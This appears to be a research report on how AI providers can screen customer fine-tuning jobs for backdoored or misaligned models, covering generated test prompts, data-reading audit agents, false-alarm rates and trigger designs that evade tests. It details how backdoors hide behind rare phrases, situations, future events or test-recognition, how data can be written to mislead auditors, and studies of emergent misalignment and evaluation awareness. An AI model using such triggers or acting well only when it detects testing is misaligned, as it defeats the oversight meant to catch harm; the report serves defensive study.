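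Gupta and colleagues tested whether Bloom could find behavior they had planted. They instructed a Claude model to act out one of ten quirks, such as flattering the user, and compared 50 conversations with it to 50 with the same model without the instruction. Bloom clearly separated the two for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. The researchers also scored 40 conversations by hand, and the best judge model ranked them in much the same order (a correlation of 0.86).

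This is good evidence that Bloom can measure a behavior that its user can describe and that appears in many situations. Bloom had an advantage because it received the same description that produced the quirk. A provider can describe the behavior it fears, but for a backdoor it would also have to describe the condition that triggers the behavior.

Bloom can miss a behavior even when given a description of it. One quirk was to become steadily more cheerful during a conversation. The model with this quirk scored only about 1 point higher than the ordinary model when GPT-5 acted out the scenarios, compared with about 6 points higher when other models acted them out.

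### What a customer can predict

Bloom generates new scenarios on every run, even with the same settings, and each conversation also depends on how the tested model replies. But the overall score changes little from run to run. This stability helps researchers compare models. In a safety screen, however, it means that new prompts still come from the same distribution, so a customer who has the generator can study that distribution for as long as they like.

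Customers can easily get the generator. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* offers anyone more than 170 built-in seeds. Suppose a provider used a public generator unchanged, and a customer generated 10,000 prompts with it. If a particular trigger appeared in none of them, the rule of three would put the chance of any one prompt containing it below 0.03%. A screen of 330 prompts would then have less than a 10% chance of including the trigger.

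The provider can publish the tool and keep the seeds secret, which is Kerckhoffs's division between the design and the key. People should probably write those seeds, because Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but good at turning one seed into a set of variants. A provider could write several hundred private seeds, draw a few dozen for each job, and have a model expand them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) instead gives Petri's auditor seeds that are instructions to invent a new scenario and not to reuse a known template. This takes less work, but it leaves the choice of scenario to a model that the customer may also have access to.

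Combining parts also produces many scenarios with little writing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI safety institute, builds each scenario from one setting for each of four factors, including how much autonomy the model has and whether it faces replacement. With five settings per factor, 20 short descriptions would yield 625 scenarios. But a customer who learned the 20 descriptions could construct all 625 scenarios.

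Machine-written prompts also have a recognizable style. Anthropic compared user messages written by Petri's auditor with a large collection of human chats. Although the auditor was instructed to write in lowercase with inconsistent spelling and grammar, it used "curious" 233 times as often as people did and "genuine" 183 times as often, and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. A model that behaved well only when a prompt had this style could pass the screen, much as Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests by checking the steering wheel to detect when they were being tested.

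*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how easily a model can tell such tests from real use. A judge saw one of Petri's coding tests next to a real session and had to say which was real. It picked the test only 4.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. Giving Petri real standing instructions, tool definitions and code raised the rate to 32.8%.

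Ordinary chat has proved harder to imitate. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that more realistic individual prompts did not make whole conversations more convincing, because the harmful subject and the unnatural course of the conversation still stood out. A screen made of single questions avoids the unnatural course but not the harmful subject. But real harmful requests also look suspicious, and Kissane and colleagues' judge mistook them for tests more often than it did ordinary coding sessions.

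Realism can also make a test less sensitive. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote its seeds and added a model that sends implausible messages back for rewriting. Together, these changes led to a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models remarked that they were being tested. But some models then overlooked the opportunities to misbehave, because these came later in the new scenarios and were surrounded by routine material.

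### Measuring the variety of generated prompts

A thousand generated prompts may contain far fewer than a thousand ideas. Bloom's diversity setting controls how many of the prompts are distinct scenarios rather than variations. At 0.2, a set of 50 has ten distinct scenarios and four variations on each. When Gupta and colleagues changed the setting, the judge's rating of the set's variety also changed.

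Repeating scenarios makes a screen less likely to include a trigger that depends on the situation rather than the wording. Suppose 1% of scenarios contain the trigger, and all variations on those scenarios contain it too. A screen with 330 distinct scenarios has a 96% chance of including the trigger. With the diversity setting at 0.2, 330 prompts cover only 66 scenarios, and the chance falls to 48%.

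*PersonaTeaming* (2026) also measures variety directly. It counts the words that prompts have in common and converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar prompts lie close together. A generator that learns from its successes tends to produce close copies of whatever worked, so *CART* (2026) requires new prompts to differ in features such as language, format or the speaker's role, and records what changed. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that a model's outputs can be either too similar or too varied, depending on the model and the data. A provider therefore has to measure how varied its own generator's prompts are.

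None of these measures can reveal a subject that is missing from every prompt. Gupta and colleagues had models write sets of 100 questions to test for political bias. They varied the model, its effort level, the examples it was given and its access to the web. Claude and Grok mostly produced requests for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly produced questions about policy. No combination produced a significant number of questions about culture. A provider that rotated among all these generators would get a more varied test, but it would still lack a significant number of questions about culture.

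People can look for such gaps. For *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), reviewers checked every machine-written scenario for realism, difficulty and relevance before use. Reviewing every prompt would be too slow for a provider that runs thousands of jobs, but the provider could review its seeds once and check a sample of the prompts.

### Tests based on the customer's data

Even a very good general generator has no reason to produce the one unusual feature that a particular customer chose. The customer's training files may contain that feature, or something close to it. Egler and colleagues built an agent that reads the files, forms a hypothesis about what the model might have learned, and tests it. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools.) Their agent was Claude Sonnet 4. It could use up to six tools:

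- read individual training examples
- have other models summarize the whole dataset
- put any question to the model before and after fine-tuning
- run the fixed list of 330 harmful prompts from Qi and colleagues
- run an adapted version of that list, with different standing instructions, altered prompts or decoded answers
- write and run computer code.

At the end, the agent wrote a report and gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

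Egler and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI models on eight harmful datasets from earlier research. Two taught the model to give harmful answers when it received particular standing instructions, and two taught it to communicate in a hidden code. One mixed a little bad data into a large harmless dataset. Another taught misconduct in a narrow area that then spread to others, and a variant made this behavior depend on a trigger. The last passed on bad behavior through data with no visible connection to it. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged nothing in most of these datasets. In the dataset that mixed bad and harmless data, it flagged some of the harmless examples and none of the bad ones.

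The five honest datasets were deliberately difficult. Two contained everyday instructions and answers, and the others covered proteins and disease, the Kashmiri language, and insecure code written for teaching.

Individual audits show most clearly why adapting the benchmark helps. One harmful model gave bad answers to 0.67% of the prompts under ordinary standing instructions, no worse than an untouched model might do. Under instructions that the agent had found in the training data, the rate was 31.3%. The agent had effectively raised the trigger probability from near zero to one, which a provider could have failed to do even after years of writing new general prompts.

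For each combination of tools, Egler and colleagues audited every model 20 times, giving 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of honest ones. The columns show the share of the harmful-model audits flagged at three false positive rates.

| Tools | 0% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Fixed benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
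| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions, fixed benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions, summaries | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Data, questions, adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data, questions, adapted benchmark, summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of the previous row, plus code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Reading the data without testing the model worked slightly better than running the fixed benchmark. Only asking the model questions was nearly useless, because an agent that doesn't know what to ask gets ordinary refusals. With everything available, the agent caught each of the eight harmful models in at least some audits, and it could often explain how the attack worked. Summaries helped it find the small amount of bad data in the mixed dataset, and running code helped it write and read the hidden codes.

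### When more tools did worse

Adding questions to the data lowered detection at a 1% false positive rate from 23.1% to 20.3%, and adding summaries to the adapted benchmark lowered it from 47.7% to 4.2%. An agent with more tools is also better at finding weaknesses in honest models, which raises their risk scores. In one audit, the agent got a harmful answer from the model trained on Alpaca, the everyday instruction data, by disguising the request. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that a strong enough auditor can break any honest model's refusals.

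The collapse to 4.2% probably has more to do with the scoring. A scale from 0 to 10 leaves many audits tied, so moving the threshold by one point can flag dozens at once. The figures are consistent with 3 honest audits and 20 harmful ones receiving a 10. No threshold would then give a false positive rate of exactly 1%, and drawing a straight line between the available points would give 4.2%. At a false positive rate of 5%, the same combination was among the best.

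The main result is just as sensitive. With all tools, a threshold of 9 flagged 90 of the 160 harmful audits and one honest audit, while a threshold of 10 flagged 10 harmful audits and no honest ones. If two more honest audits had scored 9, the same straight-line method would have given a detection rate of about 23% instead of 56.2%.

Coarse scores can cause many false alarms, as a related task shows. *SkillScreen* (2026) looks for malicious add-ons to AI agents. General-purpose models gave scores with only 13 to 60 distinct values, and the first threshold that caught 99% of the malicious add-ons also flagged 87% to 100% of the harmless ones. A model trained to produce a score caught the same share while flagging 20% to 25% of the harmless ones. A provider could also train a model to turn the agent's findings into a finer score, but it would need many more than 13 fine-tuned models as examples.

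*AuditBench* (2026) gave auditing agents a range of tools for finding hidden behaviors in models. The tools often turned up relevant evidence that the agents then failed to use, and how the researchers set up the agent mattered as much as the tool. A provider should therefore retest the agent and its tools together whenever it adds a tool.

### Pooling ten audits

Audits of the same model can reach different conclusions because an agent may fixate on a few examples. Egler and colleagues therefore ran ten audits of a model and gave the results to another agent, which could read all ten transcripts and investigate further before giving a final score. They tried this only with the data and questions.

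| | 0% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single audit | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Ten audits pooled | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

Pooling improved detection most where false alarms matter most. The pooled audits flagged almost half the harmful cases without flagging any honest ones, so this gain, unlike the 56.2% figure, does not depend on a single false alarm. It is unclear how pooling would perform if the agents had all the tools. If an honest model has weakened refusals, all ten agents might find them, and pooling would then make the false alarm more certain.

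### One false alarm in 100 audits

The 1% false positive rate is imprecise because it comes from one false positive in 100 audits. If those audits were 100 independent honest jobs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03% to 5.4%. But they covered only five models. Twenty audits of the Kashmiri model give a good idea of how the agent treats that model, but almost no idea of how it would treat a model trained on a customer's legal archive or fantasy novel.

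Five models are too few to represent honest customers. The agent might consistently flag some kinds of honest model. Even if none of the five were of those kinds, such models could make up as much as 45% of all honest jobs (at 95% confidence).

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) shows how false alarms can cluster. Its method is meant to detect models trained to give biased content on particular tasks, and one test used 48 clean models, each fine-tuned with examples of a different task. The method flagged one clean model in the first run, two in the second and one in the third. Three of these four false alarms came from the same model, which had learned to use the word "record" in nearly every answer on its task. Only two of the 48 models caused an alarm, so someone who tested five of them at random would have had an 80% chance of missing both.

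That model looked suspicious because of a habit that its legitimate training data would have explained. The method had no access to that data, but a provider does. But access to the data can also mislead. Egler and colleagues' agent gave high risk scores to the model trained on proteins and disease because it mistook the material for false medical information. An honest biotechnology company would meet the same objection every time it resubmitted.

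### What the rates mean for 100,000 jobs

Suppose a provider runs 100,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 100 are harmful. At a detection rate of 56.2%, it catches 56 of the harmful jobs and misses 44. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless jobs. Only 56 of its 1,055 flags are correct, or about 5%.

The share depends heavily on how common harmful jobs are, which outsiders do not know.

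| Harmful jobs per 100,000 | Caught | Honest jobs flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 1,000 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 56 | 999 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 562 | 990 | 36% |

With 100 harmful jobs, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.056% for half the flags to be correct. To establish a rate that low, the provider would need to audit more than 5,000 honest models without a false alarm. Academic researchers could hardly afford to do this, but a company that has already trained hundreds of thousands of models for customers could, since it can assume that nearly all of them are honest and have people examine the exceptions.

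The detection rate is uncertain too. It is an equally weighted average over eight types of attack, but hostile customers can choose the type that works best. The agent had the most trouble catching the attack with no visible connection between data and behavior. It gave the backdoored model some of the highest scores, but probably because the agent's own training had included published research on backdoors. It may do worse against attacks that nobody has written about, so the figure of 56 caught in the example could be too high.

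### Audit costs and human review

A single audit with the data and questions took about 24 steps and several minutes. It cost about $1, less than 1% of the $120 that Egler and colleagues paid on average to fine-tune a model. But a tiny fine-tuning job can be enough to remove a model's refusals, and Qi and colleagues spent less than 20 cents on one. An audit would cost more than a job that small, so a provider might have to charge a minimum price per job or absorb the cost.

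Ten pooled audits, plus the agent that reviews them, would cost roughly $11 per job, or $1.1 million for 100,000 jobs. The provider could save most of this by auditing every job once and running the pooled audits only on jobs with suspicious scores. If the single-audit threshold allowed a 5% false positive rate, about 5,000 jobs would need pooled audits, which would cost around $55,000. But single audits with these tools catch only 40.4% of harmful models at that threshold, so at most 40 of the 100 harmful models would reach the pooled audits. Auditing every job ten times would catch about 50.

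Since about 95% of the flags in the example are wrong, the provider should not block models on the agent's score alone, but it can have a person check each flag. If each of the 1,055 flags takes an hour, one person would need about six months of full-time work and would find one harmful model for every 19 hours of review. A company with 100,000 fine-tuning jobs can afford that. Review would be much less practical if the false positive rate were 5%, because the reviewer would then have about 5,000 cases to check.

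The agent's report is easier to review than a bare score because it quotes the prompts that produced harmful answers, which the reviewer can send to both the original and the fine-tuned model to compare the results. The reviewer still has to decide whether the customer intended the harm. An honest customer whose data weakened the model's refusals needs help repairing the model, while someone who planted a backdoor should lose the account. Egler and colleagues counted every flagged honest model as a false alarm, but a provider may want to find some of these models before they go into service.

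Confidentiality limits who can do the review. Customers may have uploaded medical records or unpublished research, and may be more willing to let software check these files than to let a stranger read them. Microsoft already evaluates models in a workspace private to the customer. An agent could run there and pass only the suspicious examples to a reviewer. Customers would have to permit this in order to appeal.

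### How a hostile customer might respond

To evade a general test, a hostile customer needs a trigger that ordinary prompts don't contain. If an agent also reads the training data, the customer must keep the data from revealing the trigger. This makes the attack harder, because the customer has to hide the purpose from a capable reader and still teach the behavior reliably. It is difficult to judge how much harder, because the agent's misses show that some existing attacks already come close to doing both.

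Retries reduce the benefit. If the agent has an independent 56.2% chance of catching each attempt, a customer who gets three attempts has an 82% chance of getting a model through. Repeated audits of similar data are unlikely to be fully independent, so the chance for any particular attack could be much higher or lower. But flagged files give the provider a reason to examine the customer's next submission more closely, which a failed general test does not always do.

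Egler and colleagues expect hostile customers to use data that the agent cannot understand or that distracts it. A dataset might also contain text meant to convince the agent that the job is harmless. Their attempts to distract the agent failed, though they think a sophisticated adversary might succeed. A provider can limit the damage by treating the training data as untrusted. One model could read the data and propose tests, and another that never sees the data could judge the answers. The provider should also keep the general screen as a separate requirement, so that a misled agent cannot approve a model that fails the screen.

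A stronger model would probably be a better auditor. In a comparison limited to the data and questions, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 20.3% of harmful cases at a 1% false positive rate, while OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6%. But Egler and colleagues did not use the more capable Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to work with some of the dangerous or coded material. Any provider that wants its best model to audit others has to make an exception to its own safety rules and guard that version carefully.

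The audits were also short, and the agent had only black-box access to the models. Egler and colleagues suggest longer investigations, multi-turn conversations and white-box tools. Work on white-box tools has continued with *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026), which looks for signs of harmful training in the changed weights. An agent that can only read the training data and question the model needs the data to contain a hint it can recognize. Otherwise, it has to guess the trigger, as a general prompt generator would.

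## Triggers that the test prompts never contain

An auditor who finds no hint in the training data has to question the model without knowing what to look for. If none of the provider's tests could produce the trigger, the trigger probability p is zero and adding more prompts doesn't help. Keeping the tests secret doesn't help either, because a customer doesn't need to see them to pick a trigger that no reasonable test would contain.

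Tests miss triggers for different reasons, some of which a provider can address. A trigger may be too specific to hit by chance, or it may be an ordinary situation that nobody thought to test. It may require a long conversation or several features at once, or it may be an event that hasn't happened yet.

### A phrase that nobody would guess

The simplest trigger is an arbitrary phrase. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small open model that agrees with a user's wrong answers only when the prompt begins with such a phrase, and notes that a tester would have to guess it. If the phrase is three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities. A provider that began each of 10,000 test prompts with a different phrase would have one chance in 100 million of using the trigger.

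A test prompt that comes close to the trigger may still not set off the hidden behavior. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) searched a backdoored version of Llama 2 and found several phrases close in meaning to the trigger, but none of them set off the behavior.

That model imitates one from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted backdoors to see whether safety training would remove them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), some of the backdoored models reacted to a fixed string and others to the year stated in the prompt. The models behaved much like clean ones unless the prompt contained the trigger, which increased vulnerabilities in their code up to fivefold.

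Further safety training did not reliably remove the backdoors. This included adversarial training, which provokes bad behavior and trains the model to stop. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognize their triggers better, which made them look safer than they were. So a provider cannot assume that extra safety training has made a suspicious model safe. However, Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves and did not estimate how many customers would do the same.

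An arbitrary trigger phrase takes the customer almost no effort to use, but it is conspicuous. It normally has to appear in the training data and in every harmful request, so the provider is more likely to notice it there than to guess it.

A very narrow trigger may also be less reliable. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compares two triggers trained in the same way. One always worked, but it made the model react to a whole family of similar inputs, so a fixed set of test prompts covering five plausible categories would have caught it. The same tests would have missed the other trigger, which made the model react only to close variants of itself but worked only 79% of the time on average. That failure rate may not matter to a customer who can repeat a failed request.

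### An ordinary situation that nobody tested

A trigger can also be a common situation. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, Wang and Mannby (2026) trained an open model to write secure code for a single user but to insert a security flaw when the prompt implied that other AI agents were involved. On tasks outside the training data, it wrote flawed code in 0 of 108 single-user answers and in nearly all of the 108 multi-agent answers. A provider that tested this model only with single-user prompts could miss the backdoor, however many prompts it used.

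The model reacted to the situation rather than to particular words. Technical terms about agents had no effect in a single-user prompt. When a multi-agent prompt included a promise that a person would review the code, it made little difference, and 105 of 108 answers still contained a flaw.

Testers can close this gap with new prompts that describe a system of several agents, and they don't need the customer's wording. After training on nine kinds of cue, the model also wrote flawed code for 97.6% of prompts with five kinds of cue that weren't in its training data. A version trained on three kinds did so for only 18.5%, though its dataset was also smaller, which may explain some of the difference. A customer who wants a trigger that works in many forms therefore gives testers more ways to set it off, but a narrower trigger may fail when the wording changes.

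Keeping the test prompts secret helps somewhat, because a customer who could read them would see which situations were missing. Randomization helps only if the list that prompts are drawn from includes the situation that triggers the behavior. A provider could build that list from its own product, with at least a few prompts for every tool, language and mode of use it offers.

Testers should also put the same task into different situations and compare the answers. Wang and Mannby showed an AI auditor 36 outputs from a mixture of settings and asked whether the model had a hidden rule. The auditor said yes in all ten runs on the backdoored model, but also in nine of ten runs on an untouched one. Asking for the trigger worked much better: the auditor named the right one in nine of ten runs on the backdoored model and in none on the untouched one. It could identify the trigger only because the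 sample included multi-agent prompts.

### Misconduct that stays in one context

Such triggers can arise by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models also began to give harmful advice and endorse extreme views on unrelated subjects. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fine-tuned GPT-4o did this in 20% of its answers to ordinary questions and in 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task.

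Later experiments produced a much sharper separation. The percentages are the share of misaligned answers to questions unrelated to the training data.

| Models and training | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code only (Betley and colleagues) | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code mixed with harmless chat (Dubiński and colleagues) | under 0.4% | up to 25.0% |
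| GPT-4.1, same mixture (Dubiński and colleagues) | under 2.1% | up to 43.3% |
| Three open models, bad medical advice (Saxena) | 0–1.0% | 12.2–22.8% |
| Three open models, risky financial advice (Saxena) | 6.3–16.3% | 21.3–40.0% |

Dubiński and colleagues tested adding harmless conversations to the training data as a proposed cure. This almost eliminated misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but they returned when the prompt resembled the bad examples. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, used no harmless examples, and the misconduct still appeared mostly when the trigger was present. A provider therefore can't rely on a suspicious mixture of good and bad data to identify such models.

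Among Saxena's models, those trained on financial advice gave bad answers without the trigger far more often than the others. The worst of them would give about 54 bad answers to 330 ordinary questions of this kind, so a screen could catch it without knowing the trigger. Saxena attributes this to finance overlapping with so much general knowledge that the model cannot keep the bad advice separate. Saxena also found that rephrasing a trigger reduced one model's rate of bad answers from 21.8% to between 10% and 11.2%. A tester who guesses the general idea of such a trigger can therefore still get a clear signal, but this rarely works when the trigger is an arbitrary phrase.

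Tests may miss the bad behavior even when their prompts contain the right cue. When Dubiński and colleagues followed the bad training with 10,000 harmless examples, GPT-4o's rate of bad answers with the cue fell to 0.41%. At that rate, a provider that put the cue into all 330 of its prompts would still have a 26% chance of seeing no bad answers. OpenAI had given the researchers access to fine-tuning without its safety filters, so these results don't show whether its screen would have blocked the models.

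The format of a test can also hide misconduct. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on a model that had learned to cheat during training. Safety training eliminated its misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the model worked as an agent. A screen with only single questions would miss such a problem, even in an honest customer's model.

### Triggers and behavior that are both missing from the data

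In the experiments above, a provider could have found examples of the bad behavior or its context in the customer's files. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), by Betley, Cocola and colleagues, describes a harder case, the inductive backdoor, in which the model learns both the trigger and the behavior by generalizing from examples that contain neither.

In two experiments, the training data was missing one part of the backdoor, either the trigger or the harmful behavior. In one from the same paper, as Dubiński and colleagues describe it, GPT-4.1 learned from a small number of answers that were individually harmless but together matched the biography of a notorious historical figure. The answers shared a format, which became the trigger, but none contained the harmful behavior. With the trigger, the model claimed to be that person 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers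 to 11% of unrelated questions. The researchers found nothing unusual when the trigger was absent. In Wang and Mannby's experiment, the data contained the harmful behavior, and the model generalized to new cues. Neither result shows how often a backdoor would work if both parts were missing.

A filter that judges one example at a time cannot catch this. An auditing agent might, but it would have to guess what else a model might conclude from the examples and write prompts to test each guess. Even highly varied prompts will help only if one of those guesses is right.

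A customer who depends on generalization gives up control over the resulting model. Dubiński and colleagues tried to suppress the persona by adding an explanatory instruction during training. Their models differed only in random seed, but under one new prompt some never claimed to be the historical figure, while others did so up to 90% of the time. The customer may therefore need several fine-tuning jobs to get a usable model, and each job gives the provider another chance to notice the attack.

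### Several features at once

Some triggers combine features that are common separately but rare together. Suppose a model misbehaves only when three features are present, and each appears independently in 5% of test prompts. A screen of 330 prompts will almost certainly include each feature many times, but all three occur together in only one prompt in 8,000 on average. The screen therefore has about a 4% chance of including a prompt that triggers the misbehavior.

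Randomizing which features appear in each prompt helps a great deal. If a generator includes each feature in half of its prompts, all three will appear together in about one prompt out of eight, so a set of 330 prompts will almost certainly contain the combination. If the trigger requires ten features, the chance that any of the 330 prompts contains them all falls to 28%, and with twenty it falls to 0.03%. The method also works only if the provider has thought of every feature in the trigger, and the resulting prompts may look artificial.

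Customers lose little by using such a trigger. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports that combined triggers were no less reliable than single features when used deliberately, and that they misfired on only 0.1% to 0.3% of ordinary requests, compared with about 1% for single features. A provider running 330 ordinary prompts would therefore have a 28% to 63% chance of seeing a misfire, down from 96%.

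Single-question tests cannot detect a trigger that depends on a long conversation, however many questions the provider asks. New prompts can help if they include long conversations. To save computing time, the provider can write most of a conversation in advance and have the model produce only the last reply. A customer who uses such a trigger has to recreate the conversation for every harmful request, which is slower and gives the provider more text to examine.

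### Events that have not happened

A provider cannot test a model on news that hasn't happened yet. In 2024, Price and colleagues studied models triggered by events that happened after their training data ended. *ContextBench* (2025), a collection of tests for methods that search for triggers, includes a model of this type, with headlines from 2023 standing in for later news.

A date trigger is easier to test for than an event trigger. Hubinger and colleagues' models reacted to the year stated in the prompt, and a tester can state any year. Invented headlines might set off a model that reacts to unfamiliar news in general, but they would not set off one that waits for a particular event unless the tester happened to predict that event.

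After the event, the provider can close this gap by testing deployed models on current news. If the tests are monthly and the event comes at a random time, the customer would have about two weeks on average before the next test. The customer also can't use the backdoor until the event occurs, and after that, anyone who mentions the event to the model may set it off.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

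A model can also behave well because a prompt looks like a test. Its trigger is then anything that looks like real use, and p is the chance that a test prompt looks like real use. *ContextBench* includes a simple research model that reacts to signs of an audit.

Customers may not need to teach a model to recognize tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked which were tests. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026).

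Li and colleagues then measured 12 newer models on 746 transcripts and got values from 0.76 to 0.89. The two sets of transcripts differ, so these figures do not show how much models have improved since 2025. But within each of the three commercial families tested, the newest model was the best at recognizing tests. The scores also depended on which model had written the real transcripts. This accounted for 11.25% of the variation, because all the judges found some models' writing more test-like than others'.

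OpenAI found a much larger difference between its own tests and real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own conversations as tests or real use. It identified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests, and mistook only 5.38% of real conversations for tests. Private tests were as easy to recognize as public ones. The model's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions.

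Suppose a backdoored model could recognize tests as well as GPT-5.2 did, and misbehaved only when it thought it was in real use. At a recognition rate of 98.9%, it would give about four bad answers on a screen of 330 prompts, few enough to pass if the pass mark were lenient. The backdoor would fail on only about one of the customer's real requests in 20. However, GPT-5.2 is a strong model and was answering a direct question about a complete transcript, so a smaller model may do worse while answering a prompt. A hostile customer's real requests may also look like tests, as harmful requests often did to Kissane and colleagues' judge.

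Researchers have found signs of this recognition inside models too. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) distinguished test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and argues that a safety claim should specify which kind of awareness was measured. A model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested, or may not act on the answer. In OpenAI's alignment tests, GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, far less often than it could identify the tests when asked.

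### Prompts from real conversations

If models recognize tests by their format, testers can take prompts from real conversations instead. Williams and colleagues cut off ChatGPT conversations after one of the user's messages and have a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 showed far less awareness of being tested in these conversations than in traditional tests. On all three of the researchers' measures, its rate of test awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

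The method also predicted whether types of forbidden content would become more or less common from one model to another. Where the frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, and concerned a model using its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search.

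Real conversations are most useful for finding situations that nobody thought to test, because users supply those situations themselves. They are much less useful for finding rare triggers. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a sample of 1 million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of finding it is about 10%. A phrase known to only one customer may not appear in anyone else's conversations, and conversations recorded before an event cannot contain references to it.

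Ordinary traffic also contains few of the requests that a safety screen needs. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* notes that some risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models are probably not yet doing, so a model could reasonably suspect from the task alone that it is being tested. A provider could add a harmful request to the end of a real conversation, but the sudden change of subject might reveal the test.

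Privacy rules limit which conversations a provider can use. Williams and colleagues used only de-identified conversations from people who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise conversations and everything sent through the API. Customers reach their fine-tuned models through the API, so the excluded conversations are probably the most similar to what those models receive.

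Public conversations could substitute for private ones. One source is WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. Forecasts based on 100,000 of its conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. But a hostile customer can read WildChat too. An organization can also use its own staff's work, as the UK's AI safety institute and OpenAI have done with coding sessions.

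A provider could ask its customers for permission to replay their past requests in a private workspace. This would realistically test an honest customer's model and might reveal accidental damage that general prompts miss. But a hostile customer would never use the trigger in requests that the provider was going to replay.

### How laboratory backdoors compare with real ones

Researchers' backdoors may be easier to find than a real customer's. Wang and Mannby caution that their model misbehaves either almost always or almost never, which makes the pattern easy to see. They also caution that their audit might fail on a weaker backdoor. Screening also removes clumsy attempts, and a customer whose first model is caught can try again, so the backdoors that reach deployment will be better hidden than the average attempt.

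Other evidence suggests that real backdoors could be easier to find. Customers of a hosted service control fewer training settings than researchers do. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes that training a harmful trigger can also degrade a model's behavior when the trigger is absent. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models, each under one set of standing instructions, and tested them under others. The trained behavior tended to spread more widely to other instructions when the training instructions put the model in a state close to its default (the correlations were 0.72 and 0.59 for the two base models). A customer who ties misconduct to a context close to ordinary use therefore risks exposing it to ordinary test prompts.

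Providers could unintentionally make backdoors harder to find. Zhao and colleagues propose a training method that keeps a behavior in the context where the model learned it. A provider might adopt it to protect honest customers from accidental drift, but it would also stop some backdoored behavior from leaking into other contexts, where a screen could catch it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) compares four methods of preventing emergent misalignment and finds that they differ in how often unexpected prompts still bring it out. Before adopting any such method, a provider should plant backdoors in some of its own models and check whether its screen still finds them.

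## What has been proved about hidden triggers

A proof can cover every possible test, including those not yet invented, as long as its assumptions hold, while an experiment can show that one test misses one backdoor. Cryptographers have proved that someone who controls a model's training can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of questioning will find. A later proof gives conditions under which a defender can recognize a trigger when someone uses it. A fine-tuning service doesn't quite fit the assumptions of either proof, so a provider has to check which parts apply to it.

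### A bank that spot-checks a loan model

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The classifier reads an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or rejects the loan. Before using it, the bank tests it on applications the company has never seen. If it decides 950 out of 1,000 correctly, the bank can be fairly sure the classifier's accuracy is between about 93.5% and 96.5%.

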